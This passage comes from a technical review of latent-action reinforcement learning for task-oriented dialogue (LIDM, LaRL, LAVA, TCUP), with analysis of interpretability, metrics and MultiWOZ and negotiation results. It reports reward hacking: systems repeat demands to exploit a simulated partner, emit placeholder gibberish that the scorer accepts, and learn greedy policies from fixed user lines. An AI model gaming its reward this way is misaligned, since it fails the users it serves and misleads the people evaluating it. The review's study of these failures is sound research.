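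People who talked to the systems hardly noticed a difference in success. Wen and colleagues paid crowd workers to hold 200 conversations with each model and rate them, with comprehension and naturalness on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Model | Success | Turns per conversation | Naturalness | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 91.5% | 4.45 | 4.08 | 4.21 |
| LIDM | 92.0% | 4.54 | 4.29 | 4.40 |
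| LIDM after RL | 93.0% | 4.29 | 4.28 | 4.40 |

Success rose by one percentage point after reinforcement learning, or two conversations out of 200. But both versions of LIDM sounded more natural than the predecessor, a statistically significant difference. Wen and colleagues attributed this to sampling codes, which lets the system vary its replies.

The LIDM paper attributes the gap between 63.2% on the corpus and 92.0% with people to the corpus measure, whose fixed user lines favour "greedy" policies that give information early. If the system asks which area the user prefers, a live user would answer, but the next recorded line may not, and the system may never get another chance to name a restaurant or give its phone number.

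The reward came from the same fixed dialogues, so training also favoured greedy policies. Wen ruled out a simulated user in 2018 because building one that converses in free text was "an AI-complete problem", meaning as hard as general intelligence. Pre-trained language models had made it feasible by the time *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (2022) built such a simulator, which it did because using fixed user lines penalises correct replies that follow a different policy from the clerk's.

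### Code 0 and the greedy agent

Wen and colleagues printed three conversations between people and the 100-code model, with the most probable codes at each turn, their probabilities and the reply each would produce. In the conversation from before reinforcement learning, code 0 appears at every turn:

| The user | Probability of code 0 | Reply under code 0 |
|---|---|---|
| asks for Indonesian food | 0.71 | apologises that there is none and asks if the user would like something else |
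| asks about Indian food | 0.59 | reports nine restaurants in the east and offers their address |
| chooses the east side | 0.62 | recommends Curry Prince and offers its telephone number |
| requests the address and phone number | 0.15 | gives both and asks if the user needs more help |
| says thank you and goodbye | 0.57 | says thank you and goodbye |

Only the last reply resembles the 138 farewells that originally defined the code. Wen and colleagues attributed the mismatch to noise from sampling during variational inference. Noise may explain why unrelated replies ended up under one code, but each reply also suits its moment in the conversation, and the information needed for that must come from the state. *Deep Generative Models for Natural Language Processing* (Miao, 2017), a thesis by one of LIDM's developers, describes the ability of one intention to generate different replies in different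 contexts as a property of the model. That would be harmless if only the restaurant's name changed, but an apology and a farewell are different dialogue acts.

The other two conversations come from the model after reinforcement learning. One opens with the same two requests. Code 0 still produces the apology about Indonesian food, with a probability of 0.61. But when the user asks about Indian food, code 0 is no longer among the three codes shown. Code 93 has the highest probability, 0.51, and the agent immediately gives the address and telephone number of a restaurant called the Gandhi. The user says goodbye after three exchanges instead of five, without choosing a part of town. In the last conversation, a user asks for cheap Chinese food in the centre, and codes 15, 5 and 93 all produce nearly the same sentence with the address and phone number of Golden House.

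Since the decoder did not change in this stage, reinforcement learning could only make some of its existing replies more likely. Before reinforcement learning, code 84 would already have produced the greedy reply, which gives Curry Prince's number without a request, but the code's probability was only 0.19.

### How well people could read or steer the codes

Wen and colleagues reported no measure of how well the codes group similar replies. The eight clusters don't measure this, because they come from the clustering algorithm, not the trained model. Even if the codes did group similar replies, that would be weak evidence for the codes in particular, since the predecessor's continuous action vectors already formed visible clusters by reply type.

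The paper did not test prediction either, but its printed conversations allow a rough check. Six of the eight codes in the cluster table appear in them, and five of those mostly behave as their clusters suggest. Code 34 produces a question about the area all three times it appears, code 1 always produces "you are welcome" and a goodbye, and code 85 produces an offer of further help. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny, and the exception is code 0, the most probable code at four of the five turns in the first conversation. A developer could not reconstruct that conversation from a log of its top codes, which would be 0, 0, 0, 3, 0.

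The lists of alternative replies come closer to an intervention test. Within each list, the context stays fixed and the reply changes with the code. After the question about Indian food, code 0 produces a reply giving the number of restaurants, code 30 produces one naming a restaurant, and code 34 produces a question about which area the user wants. The decoder therefore uses the code, at least in these contexts. But the lists show only codes the policy already rated as likely, and nobody set a single code across many contexts and counted the resulting acts.

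Wen and colleagues based their claim of interpretability on these lists, writing that the response makes it easy to see what an intention represents. The lists show the reply each code would produce now. This is enough for an operator supervising a live conversation, who can generate the reply for every code and pick the best, but it is not enough for writing rules in advance. For example, a developer who wants to stop the agent from giving out phone numbers before anyone asks could block code 93, but codes 5, 15 and 84 can do the same thing. Code 0 can also give a phone number, and blocking it would also remove the apology for missing restaurants.

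## Latent actions in place of words (LaRL, 2019)

Zhao and colleagues introduced Latent Action Reinforcement Learning (LaRL) in 2019 to replace word-level reinforcement learning, which tended to raise rewards while degrading the language. LaRL needs no automatic labels. Its decoder receives only the latent action, so that action has to carry far more information than one of LIDM's 100 codes. The action consists of either ten discrete variables with twenty values each or 200 continuous numbers.

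### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

Some of the best-documented failures of word-level training come from a negotiation game called DealOrNoDeal. For *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 conversations in which two crowd workers divided a pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player has private values for the items, which add up to 10 points for the whole pool. In one game, a book was worth 6 points to the first player, a hat 4 and the three balls nothing, while the second player valued each ball at 2. If the first player takes the book and the hat and the second takes the balls, the first scores 10 and the second scores 6. If they fail to agree, both score zero.

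Lewis and colleagues trained a network to imitate these conversations, then improved it with word-level reinforcement learning in games against a copy of the imitation model. Training both sides drove the language away from human usage, so they kept the copy fixed and added one imitation update after every four reinforcement updates.

The average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 against the imitation model but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people. The share of games with people that ended in a deal also dropped, from 76.5% to 67.3%. Lewis and colleagues found that models trained or programmed to maximise points tended to rephrase the same demand at every turn. The imitation model often gave in to this, but many people preferred to end the game without a deal.

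### Codes for what a message leads to

Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, gave each message in this game a discrete code more than a year before LaRL. They pointed out that swapping "one" for "two" barely changes a message's wording but can change the deal completely. A code trained to reconstruct a message, as in LIDM, tends to group messages by wording. They instead trained the code to predict what happens after the message.

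Each message $x_t$ receives one of 50 codes. A prediction network, which gets the items on the table and the codes so far but none of the earlier words, has to predict the next message $x_{t+1}$ and the deal $a_t$ that the players would reach if the conversation stopped there. Real conversations contain only a final deal, so a separate classifier estimates the earlier ones. For every message, training tries all 50 codes and keeps the best:

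$$z_t^*=\arg\max_z\;\log\big[p(x_{t+1},a_t\,|\,A,z,z_{<t})\;p(z\,|\,A,x_t)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the set of items and $z_{<t}$ are the earlier codes. The conversation is likely to continue in the same way whether a player asks for the only hat or offers everything except the hat, so the two messages can share a code even if they have few words in common.

A second model then learns to use the codes. Its policy picks a code based on the conversation and the player's values, and its decoder writes a message from the code and the conversation. The decoder does not receive the values, so it depends on the code for information about what the player wants. Reinforcement learning adjusts only the policy.

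Before any reinforcement learning, this model averaged 6.75 points against a word-by-word model, while a comparison model closer to LIDM averaged 4.68. After reinforcement learning, this model scored 6.26 against people, who rated its language 3.60 out of 5. The word-by-word model scored 6.01 and was rated 3.52. This model repeated a message word for word in 1% of simulated games, compared with 12% for a version that applied reinforcement learning to all its parameters.

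Yarats and Lewis printed two randomly sampled messages for each of five codes as evidence of what the codes mean, with two books, one hat and two balls to divide. Each message implies a split of the items, and the table below gives the share the speaker would keep.

| Code | Codes learned from what follows | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hat and one book, in both messages | hat and both balls; one book and both balls |
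| 2 | hat, in both messages | both books and hat; both books and one ball |
| 3 | both books and one ball, in both messages | hat and one book; both books and one ball |
| 4 | both books and hat, in both messages | both books and hat; hat |
| 5 | both books and one ball, in both messages | both books and both balls; one of each |

The two messages in each of the five pairs propose the same deal in the middle column but different deals in the right column. Codes 3 and 5 have the same meaning, which is unsurprising because there are 50 codes and only 18 ways to divide this pool. A person could label these codes with deals, but ten messages are a small sample, and nobody counted how often setting a code by hand produced its deal.

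A planning experiment suggests indirectly that the codes separate messages with different consequences. The model drafted several messages, simulated the rest of the conversation for each, and sent the one with the best expected score. Against a partner that did not plan, it averaged 7.81 points when it sampled the drafts as different strings of words and 8.41 when it wrote each draft from a different code.

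However, the labels would not carry over between games with different items, because each set of items has its own 50 codes. The method also requires an outcome, such as a deal, that a classifier can estimate from half a conversation.

### How LaRL builds an action

LaRL returns to learning from the reply itself, but with a much larger set of actions. In the discrete version, a network turns the context into ten probability distributions, one for each latent variable, and the model draws a value from each. The probability of the combination is the product of the ten values' probabilities. Each variable $m$ has its own codebook, which maps the value $z_m$ to a learned vector $E_m(z_m)$.

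The simplest way to pass these to the decoder is to add up the ten vectors. Zhao and colleagues expected the sum to lose detail in long replies that perform several acts, so they also built a version with attention, which weights the vectors afresh for every word:

$$\alpha_{mi}=\mathrm{softmax}_m\big(h_i^\top W_a E_m(z_m)\big),\qquad c_i=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\alpha_{mi}\,E_m(z_m)$$

Here $h_i$ is the decoder's internal state at word $i$, $W_a$ is a learned matrix, and $c_i$ is the weighted mixture that helps determine that word. For example, in a reply that confirms a booking and then gives a phone number, one variable could have the most weight in the first half and another in the second.

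Such a division of labour would make the variables easier to interpret, but Zhao and colleagues did not report whether it occurred. The ten weights add up to 1, so changing the value of one variable changes the influence of the other nine.

In the continuous version, the 200 numbers set the decoder's initial state. In both versions, the decoder stays frozen during reinforcement learning.

### What the lite ELBO rewards

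The usual ELBO trains the decoder on latent actions from the inference network, but in live use they come from the policy, so the decoder may receive combinations unlike those in its training. Zhao and colleagues call this mismatch exposure bias in the latent space. They removed it by dropping the inference network and training the decoder on the policy's own choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lite}}=\mathbb{E}_{p(z|c)}[\log p(x|z)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p(z|c)\,\|\,p(z)\,]$$

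This objective is called the "lite" ELBO. The prior $p(z)$ is now fixed, uniform for discrete variables and standard normal for continuous ones. The weight $\beta$ was 0.01.

After imitation training, the change lowered perplexity on MultiWOZ from 12.01 to 4.05 for the discrete model with attention and from 712 to 4.06 for the Gaussian model. The small penalty also mattered. In the negotiation game, the discrete model without attention reached a reward of 7.27 with the penalty and 4.23 without it. Zhao and colleagues explained that without the penalty, the policy has such low entropy that it hardly explores during reinforcement learning.

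The lite ELBO also hurts interpretability, as an invented example can show. Suppose that in one context clerks ask a question half the time and offer a booking half the time. Suppose also that the policy picks each of two codes half the time. In one model, the first code produces a question 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. In another, both codes produce a question half the time.

| Objective | Distinct codes | Blurred codes |
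|---|---|---|
| True log-likelihood | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Ordinary ELBO, exact inference network | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Lite ELBO, without the penalty | −1.20 | −0.69 |

When the clerk asked a question, an exact inference network would mostly assign it to the first code. The lite ELBO draws the code independently of the reply, so half the time it scores the question under the code that makes it unlikely. The average log probability is ½ ln 0.9 + ½ ln 0.1 = −1.20 for both the question and the booking offer.

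The ordinary ELBO thus scores the two models equally, while the lite ELBO scores the blurred one higher. At the lite ELBO's optimum, all the codes that the policy uses in a context lead to the same mix of replies, and codes can differ only between contexts. They would then represent situations rather than choices, as Lubis and colleagues suspected.

A trained network may not come close to this extreme. To the extent that it does, reinforcement learning can improve a reply only by picking a code from a different situation, such as one in which clerks usually gave a phone number.

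### Similar rewards, different language

Zhao and colleagues compared LaRL with word-level training on DealOrNoDeal and MultiWOZ. In the negotiation game, both systems played against a simulated partner that imitated human players. The word-level system again received one imitation update for every four reinforcement updates, while LaRL received no imitation updates.

| DealOrNoDeal | Perplexity | Reward | Games with a deal | Distinct messages |
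|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level model, imitation only | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Word-level model after RL | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| LaRL, imitation only | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| LaRL after RL | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level model won slightly more points, but it used only five different messages in the whole test. It had learned to exploit a weakness in the simulated partner, which gave in if the model kept demanding the hat and the ball. In one game printed in the paper, the partner objected that it needed the hat. The model wrote "I need the hat and ball" three times in all, and the partner accepted.

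LaRL's 202 messages included questions about the partner's preferences and a variety of offers, which Zhao and colleagues took as evidence of new strategies. The evidence is stronger for varied language than for better bargaining. In both printed LaRL games, the model produced two differently worded requests for the same items, and the partner then gave it every item that had value for it in the game. Lewis and colleagues had found that rephrased demands work less well on people, and Zhao and colleagues did not test LaRL with people.

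On MultiWOZ, both systems replied to the fixed user lines of recorded dialogues, and the reward was task success.

| MultiWOZ | Perplexity | BLEU | Inform rate | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level model, imitation only | 3.98 | 18.9 | 71.3% | 61.0% |
| Word-level model after RL | 17.11 | 1.4 | 80.5% | 79.1% |
| LaRL, imitation only | 4.05 | 19.1 | 68.0% | 57.4% |
| LaRL after RL | 5.22 | 12.8 | 82.8% | 79.2% |

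After reinforcement learning, the word-level model and LaRL have almost identical success rates, but their replies differ. When a user wanted a train that left on a given day and arrived by a given time, the word-level model began "[train_id] is leaving [value_place] on [value_day] on [value_day] on" and continued with "[train_id] [train_id] [value_count] [train_id] leaving". LaRL named a train, gave both places and both times, and offered to book it. The scoring script accepts either reply because it checks for the right placeholders but not for grammar.

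One imitation update for every 100 reinforcement updates made the word-level replies readable again but limited the gain in success. To compare this trade-off across systems, Zhao and colleagues plotted the best reward each reached below a given perplexity. LaRL got most of its reward at low perplexity, while the word-level systems could gain reward only if perplexity rose.

LaRL's language also changed, even though its decoder was frozen, and BLEU fell from 19.1 to 12.8. Some of this drop is harmless, because a system that gives more information than the clerk did will share fewer phrases with the clerk. But the policy can also pick combinations that the decoder rarely or never received during imitation.

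### Word-level training with larger models

Large language models have since made word-level training much less fragile. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had GPT-3.5 play a version of DealOrNoDeal against itself for ten rounds of 500 games. After each round, they fine-tuned it on the conversations with above-average scores. Its score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9 without any human negotiation data. Its vocabulary shrank, but people could still negotiate with it.

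Almost all of this gain came from following the rules and reaching valid deals more often. In games with people that ended in a deal, scores did not rise with training. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports more strategic change in a 30-billion-parameter model, which moved from naive bargaining to persuasion and earned more than twice the reward of larger models.

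The weaknesses of the 2017 and 2019 work remain. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) still trains its negotiator against a fixed partner, in six games including DealOrNoDeal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) warns that training against a single fixed opponent may teach a model to exploit that opponent. In its experiments, sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal both earned zero reward, and reinforcement learning made the model less selective.

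Language can still degrade under reinforcement learning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) explains that rewarding only the final answer puts no pressure on the reasoning a model writes before it, so the reasoning can drift into wording that people struggle to follow. But readable replies alone are a weaker reason to use latent actions than they were in 2019.

### Ten trillion combinations

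LaRL keeps the replies readable, but Zhao and colleagues evaluated only the replies and did not test the latent actions for grouping, prediction or intervention. Lubis and colleagues later examined the groupings and found clearer clusters for domains, such as hotels and trains, than for dialogue acts.

Inspecting every combination at one per second would take more than 300,000 years. An analyst could instead study the 200 individual values, for example by fixing variable 3 at value 7 and sampling replies while the other nine variables vary. But training allows the effect of one value to depend on the others, and there are 18,000 ways to fix just two variables at once.

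Because the decoder does not receive the context, an analyst can learn what a single combination of latent values does from one batch of samples. An operator could save the combination that produced a good booking offer and reuse it whenever a booking is possible.

That would give controllability without interpretability. It would help little in reading a log, because the policy may have picked a combination that nobody has saved.

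### Categorical or Gaussian

Zhao and colleagues concluded that discrete variables suit reinforcement learning better than continuous ones. In the negotiation game, the Gaussian model had the higher reward after imitation, 4.48 compared with 2.7 for the discrete model. After reinforcement learning, the discrete model's best reward was 7.27 and the Gaussian model's was 6.67. Training on Gaussian actions was unstable and often diverged. Lubis and colleagues reran both types on MultiWOZ, where each had a success rate of about 57% after imitation. Reinforcement learning raised the discrete model's rate to 78.2% and the Gaussian model's to 66.5%.

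Vlastelica, Ernst and Szarvas disputed the conclusion in *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies*. They attributed the poor results to the training procedure and changed it in several ways for their own system, TCUP:

- **Imitation:** They restored the inference network. A coin flip decides whether the decoder trains on its latent action or on the policy's, so the decoder gets used to both.
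- **Gradient:** Each reinforcement update averages over several dialogues instead of one, which makes it less noisy.
- **Penalty:** The reward falls as the policy moves away from the standard normal distribution.
- **Replay:** Some training examples are earlier replies that succeeded, which keeps the policy near behaviour that already works.

The penalty is meant to keep the policy out of regions that the decoder was not trained on, a problem Zhao and colleagues had suspected. For a coordinate with centre $\mu$ and width 1, the divergence is $\mu^2/2$. Moving the centre from 0 to 1 therefore adds 0.5 to the penalty before weighting, and moving it from 0 to 5 adds 12.5.

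With these changes, the Gaussian version had the higher success rate:

| TCUP version | Success rate | BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 95.9% | 10.3 | 1,838 |
| Categorical | 92.1% | 14.3 | 1,490 |

These success rates are not comparable with LaRL's 79.2%, because the official scoring script had changed. When Lubis and colleagues rescored one of their models with the new script, its success rate rose from 83.4% to 94.8%. Their Gaussian model is a fairer comparison, because Vlastelica and colleagues reran it under the new scoring. It averaged 73.3% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

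The results show that Gaussian actions can work well, but not that they are better. The Gaussian version gained 3.8 points of success but lost 4.0 points of BLEU. Vlastelica and colleagues also found that changing the regularisation strength trades one measure for the other, so part of the difference may come from where each version sits on that trade-off.

The experiments also show that a frozen decoder does not guarantee readable language. Without enough regularisation, the Gaussian policy reached very high success rates but a BLEU score of effectively zero. When a user asked for a booking reference, one such system repeated the placeholder for the hotel's name dozens of times, mixed with phone numbers and the fragment "-ly". The latent policy had exploited the same weakness in the scoring script as the word-level model of 2019. The regularised system still did this to some extent, and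 in one printed dialogue it listed the placeholder for a restaurant's name about twenty times in a single reply.

The choice of variable matters more for legibility than these scores suggest. A discrete action is a row of ten whole numbers that can recur exactly, so an analyst can collect every reply generated from it. A Gaussian action is a row of 200 decimals that will almost never recur, so the analyst has to look at the replies whose vectors lie closest to it instead.

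Regularisation helps here because it keeps the policy near vectors with known replies. *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* mapped the latent space in two dimensions and found that actions formed clear groups by domain after imitation. The groups blurred after unregularised reinforcement learning but stayed distinct with replay. The Caliński–Harabasz index compares the spread between groups with the spread inside them. It was 345 for domains and 81 for dialogue acts after imitation, and 329 and 79 after regularised reinforcement learning.

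This is evidence only of grouping, and Vlastelica and colleagues did not set any latent values by hand. An operator could copy the whole latent vector of a known reply, much as they could reuse a saved LaRL combination. Adjusting a single coordinate is less promising, since the standard normal prior is the same in every direction and does not tie any coordinate to a dialogue act.

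## Latent actions learned from the responses themselves (LAVA, 2020)

Lubis and colleagues suspected that LaRL's latent actions encode the situation rather than the system's move, which would help explain why these models remained hard to interpret and control. Reinforcement learning is supposed to choose between moves, so they wanted a latent space in which similar moves lie close together and a point between two moves produces a sensible response.

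LAVA (latent action via variational autoencoding) keeps LaRL's discrete and continuous latent actions and its decoder, which doesn't take the dialogue context as input. But LAVA learns the latent space partly from the clerks' replies.

### An autoencoder for replies

An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. LAVA's encoder takes a reply $x$ and nothing else, turns it into a distribution over latent actions, and passes a sample to the decoder, which has to reproduce the reply:

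$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{vae}}=\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\mathrm{KL}[\,q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\,]$$

Like the reply-only inference network of Zhao, Lee and Eskenazi, this encoder represents a reply the same way in every context. The latent action has to retain whatever distinguishes one reply from another, including the domain, the details mentioned and the wording as well as the dialogue act. The method needs no labels, and one training run took one to three hours on a single graphics card.

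The autoencoder requires a finished reply as input, so it cannot generate replies in a conversation by itself. Lubis and colleagues tried three ways of combining it with a policy.

The pre-training approach trains the autoencoder first, then replaces its encoder with a new one that receives the context. In one version, all parameters continue to train on the lite ELBO. A selective version freezes the latent space and the decoder, so the new encoder has to learn which existing latent action suits each context.

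The informed prior keeps the autoencoder's encoder and uses it as a guide. The policy no longer pays a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution. It pays for departing from the latent distribution of the reply that the clerk actually wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}=\mathbb{E}_{p(z|c)}[\log p(x|z)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}[\,p(z|c)\,\|\,q(z|x)\,]$$

If the clerk asked about parking, training pulls the policy towards the latent actions that the autoencoder associates with that question. The weight $\beta$ was 0.1, ten times its value in the other versions.

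Multitask training starts from scratch with two encoders, one for contexts and one for replies, that share a latent space and a decoder. The model takes one training step on reconstructing a reply from itself for every ten steps on producing a reply from the context.

Even with the informed prior, the lite ELBO can still favor blurred codes, meaning codes that all produce the same mixture of replies. In the invented example from the discussion of LaRL, clerks ask a question half the time and offer a booking half the time, and the policy picks each of two codes half the time. Suppose the autoencoder assigns questions to the first code with probability 0.9 and booking offers to the second with probability 0.9. The new penalty is then 0.51, or 0.05 after weighting. It does not involve the decoder, so it is the same whether the codes are distinct or blurred. The objective is −1.26 for a decoder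 with distinct codes and −0.74 for one with blurred codes, so the blurred codes still score higher. Starting the decoder from the autoencoder's weights and training it only briefly protects the meaning of the codes. The informed-prior model converged in under 20 passes through the data, compared with 80 to 85 for typical training without an autoencoder.

The selective version avoids the problem, since its decoder cannot change after the autoencoder has trained it.

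### Higher success, same fall in BLEU

For reinforcement learning, Lubis and colleagues copied LaRL's procedure. These are the success rates on MultiWOZ under the original scoring script, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Discrete | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| LaRL, rerun | 57.3% → 78.2% | 57.1% → 66.5% |
| LAVA, pre-training | 58.6% → 77.1% | 54.6% → 62.3% |
| LAVA, selective pre-training | 54.7% → 79.9% | 53.9% → 61.8% |
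| LAVA, informed prior | 58.0% → 83.4% | 58.7% → 65.0% |
| LAVA, multitask | 51.1% → 81.0% | 49.3% → 70.4% |

The discrete model with the informed prior did best, succeeding in about 50 more of the 1,000 test dialogues than the LaRL rerun. Its BLEU score fell from 0.18 to 0.12 during reinforcement learning, as LaRL's did, so better-organised latent actions did not keep the replies closer to the clerks'. With Gaussian actions, three of the four LAVA versions ended up below LaRL. The table gives each method's best performance, so differences of a point or two mean little.

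A revised scoring script raised the best model's success rate from 83.4% to 94.8%. The original script required a train's ID whenever a suitable train existed, even if the user had not requested it, and the revision removed this requirement. On MultiWOZ 2.1, a corrected edition of the corpus, the same method reached 83.6% under the revised script. Lubis and colleagues also trained a version that receives only the conversation, without the user's constraints or the database result, and it reached 81.8%.

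The clerks' own replies scored 82.3%, more than twelve points below LAVA's. Such a large lead for a small network is surprising, and its replies give some reason for suspicion. When Nekvinda and Dušek rescored LAVA with their own script, its success rate was 93.5%, against 90.9% for the clerks, but it used only 176 different words and placeholders where the clerks used 1,407. They also printed LAVA's replies to two users with unrelated requests. One was researching plant life and wanted information about the botanic gardens, and the other wanted an expensive restaurant in the centre serving any cuisine. LAVA gave both users a name, an address, a postcode and a phone number, in replies that differed only by one "the".

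Reinforcement learning had already produced this greedy behaviour in LIDM. Nekvinda and Dušek had removed the domain from the placeholders, so the original replies, and presumably the latent actions behind them, would have had the same act but different domains.

### What the cluster index rewards

To find out whether latent actions group by dialogue act, Lubis and colleagues used the Caliński–Harabasz index. For $n$ points with $k$ different labels, it is

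$$CH=\frac{\sum_{q=1}^{k} n_q\,\|m_q-m\|^2}{\sum_{q=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_q}\|x-m_q\|^2}\times\frac{n-k}{k-1}$$

where $C_q$ is the set of points with label $q$, $n_q$ is their number, $m_q$ is their centre and $m$ is the centre of all the points.

Suppose latent actions are points on a line, with two questions at 0 and 2 and two booking offers at 10 and 12. The group centres are 1 and 11, and the overall centre is 6. The spread between groups is 2 × 25 + 2 × 25 = 100, the spread inside them is 4, and the index is (100/4) × 2 = 50. If the questions were at 0 and 10 and the offers at 2 and 12, the index would be 0.08. With many points and random labels, the index is close to 1.

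| Model | Domain, before → after RL | Dialogue act, before → after RL |
|---|---|---|
| LaRL, discrete | 93.2 → 121.2 | 23.3 → 17.5 |
| LAVA, informed prior, discrete | 104.9 → 158.0 | 25.3 → 41.8 |
| LAVA, multitask, discrete | 25.4 → 247.9 | 6.6 → 16.9 |
| LaRL, Gaussian | 47.9 → 71.5 | 13.0 → 13.3 |
| LAVA, informed prior, Gaussian | 106.5 → 128.5 | 20.0 → 19.1 |
| LAVA, multitask, Gaussian | 66.5 → 80.1 | 16.9 → 18.5 |

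The first two rows are the main evidence for LAVA. Reinforcement learning made LaRL's domain groups more distinct but its act groups less distinct, while LAVA's best model improved on both. Before reinforcement learning, the two models' act scores were only two points apart, so the autoencoder alone had made little difference by this measure.

Lubis and colleagues concluded that good dialogue performance goes with a balanced improvement in both scores. The other rows fit that conclusion less well. After reinforcement learning, the discrete multitask model had a lower act score than LaRL (16.9 against 17.5) but a higher success rate. Of the three Gaussian models in the table, the one with the informed prior had the highest act score and the lowest success rate. The two pre-trained versions have no cluster scores, although there is most reason to expect stable meanings from the selective one.

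High scores can also be a bad sign. If the four points in the first example moved to 0.9, 1.1, 10.9 and 11.1, the index would rise from 50 to 5,000, but two different questions would be almost indistinguishable. Lubis and colleagues call this cluster overfitting and attribute the multitask model's domain score of 247.9 to it.

The size of the index also depends on the number of points. If 10,000 replies carried 15 act labels, a score of 41.8 would mean that the labels account for about 5.5% of the spread in latent space, and 17.5 would mean 2.4%. Both scores would be far above chance, but most of the variation would still lie within acts. Comparing scores between types of latent variable is also risky. *Taming Continuous Posteriors for Latent Variational Dialogue Policies* reports much higher scores for its Gaussian actions than for LAVA's discrete ones, but warns against comparing them directly.

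A more serious difficulty is that the index cannot settle the question Lubis and colleagues started with. They computed the policy's latent action for each context and compared it with the "true" act. That act appears to be the one in the clerk's recorded reply, since MultiWOZ labels the clerks' replies and not the model's. Latent actions that encoded only the user's goodbye would still form a neat group, because clerks nearly always say goodbye in return.

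The same uncertainty affects the comparison before and after reinforcement learning, which changes only the policy's choices. If the policy learns to give a phone number where the clerk asked a question, the point moves but keeps the label "question". LaRL's act score may therefore have dropped because its policy moved away from the clerks' habits, even though its latent actions kept their meanings.

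Lubis and colleagues also plotted the latent actions with t-SNE, a method that places points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. LaRL's act clusters became less distinct after reinforcement learning, while those of LAVA's best model became tighter. The maps use the same points and labels as the index and share its ambiguity, and t-SNE can distort the size of clusters and the gaps between them.

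### A walk from a hotel to a taxi

A latent traversal comes closer to testing what the latent actions do, because it decodes them into responses. Lubis and colleagues chose two contexts in which the clerks had performed similar acts in different domains. They moved in steps from the latent action for one context to the latent action for the other, generating a response at every step.

| Step | LaRL | LAVA, informed prior |
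|---|---|---|
| Start | describes a hotel, offers to book a room | describes a hotel, offers to book a room |
| 1 | asks what the user would like to know | recommends a hotel, offers to book a room |
| 2 | gives a hotel's address, offers to book it | gives the reference number for a train |
| 3 | gives a restaurant's address, offers to book a table | apologises that it cannot book, offers a room at a restaurant |
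| 4 | gives a restaurant's address and phone number | apologises that it cannot book, offers other help |
| 5 | describes a hotel, offers to book it | offers to book now |
| End | confirms a taxi, gives the contact number | confirms a taxi, gives the contact number |

The LAVA paper described LAVA's path as a smooth transition with a consistent underlying action, and said that LaRL's path wandered into other actions. The replies support a weaker claim. All five of LAVA's intermediate replies relate to booking, compared with three of LaRL's. But the action in LAVA's replies changes from an offer to a completed train booking, then to two statements that booking is impossible, then back to an offer. Neither end of the path involves a train, and a room at a restaurant makes no sense in any domain. LaRL's three booking replies all perform the same act as its starting point.

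The responses along LAVA's path therefore stay on one topic more consistently than they keep the same dialogue act. That is still useful to a developer who wants to know roughly what a region of latent space contains, but the comparison uses only one pair of contexts, and LaRL might have done better on a different pair.

Traversing discrete actions also raises a technical problem, because a variable has no values between 7 and 8. One can replace the ten values one at a time or mix their learned vectors. A mixture may produce a fluent sentence, but the policy can never pick that mixture.

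After reinforcement learning, LAVA's traversal gave the same replies as before, while LaRL's improved. With a frozen decoder, the unchanged replies suggest that the policy still picked the same latent actions in these two contexts.

### From clusters to control

An operator cannot use a cluster plot to identify the latent action that produces a question about parking, or to check that the action works. Most points in a region may be labelled "request", but the centre of that region could still decode into a different act.

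The autoencoder offers a practical way to control the system by example, without naming any code, although Lubis and colleagues did not use it for this purpose. Someone could type "Do you need free parking?", let the encoder convert the sentence into a latent action, and then force the system to use it. This would be easy to test by encoding a few hundred sentences whose acts are known, decoding each latent action several times, and counting how many of the new replies perform the original act. As with a saved LaRL combination, the operator could reuse a latent action that passes wherever the reply fits the conversation. How well this works depends on how much the decoder has changed since it was trained as part of the autoencoder.

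### When the user's next line is already written

The 94.8% success rate was measured with fixed user lines, as in LIDM's corpus test, a problem Lubis and colleagues acknowledged in 2020. In an example from *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?*, the system asks a user who wants Indian food which part of town would suit, and the recorded user replies that expensive would be great, because the original clerk had asked about the price. Fixed lines favour greedy policies, and because the same score served as the reward, training rewarded LAVA's policy for being greedy.

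The distortion can also lower a system's score. *Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* found that MTTOD, a system built on a pre-trained language model, succeeded in 85.4% of dialogues with fixed user lines and 91.0% with a simulated user who could react. MTTOD had learned by imitation, so it was not specially adapted to dialogues in which the user's lines ignore its replies.

LaRL, a latent-action system, did far worse in conversations with a simulated user than on the corpus. In *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested it on 1,000 goals with a simulated user that followed hand-written rules. LaRL succeeded in between 30.8% and 47.7% of these conversations, compared with 79.2% on the corpus. A traditional pipeline that chose dialogue acts by hand-written rules succeeded in 80.9% with the same simulated user.

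Part of the drop comes from errors in tracking the user's constraints rather than from the policy. The corpus test supplies these constraints without errors, whereas a live system needs a tracker to extract them from the conversation. LaRL's 17-point range comes entirely from swapping one tracker for another.

### A critic trained on recorded dialogues

In *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2022) tried to get a more reliable score from the same recordings. Offline reinforcement learning uses only existing data. Its central component here is a critic, a network that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return if the system gives reply $a$ in situation $s$ and then follows its own policy.

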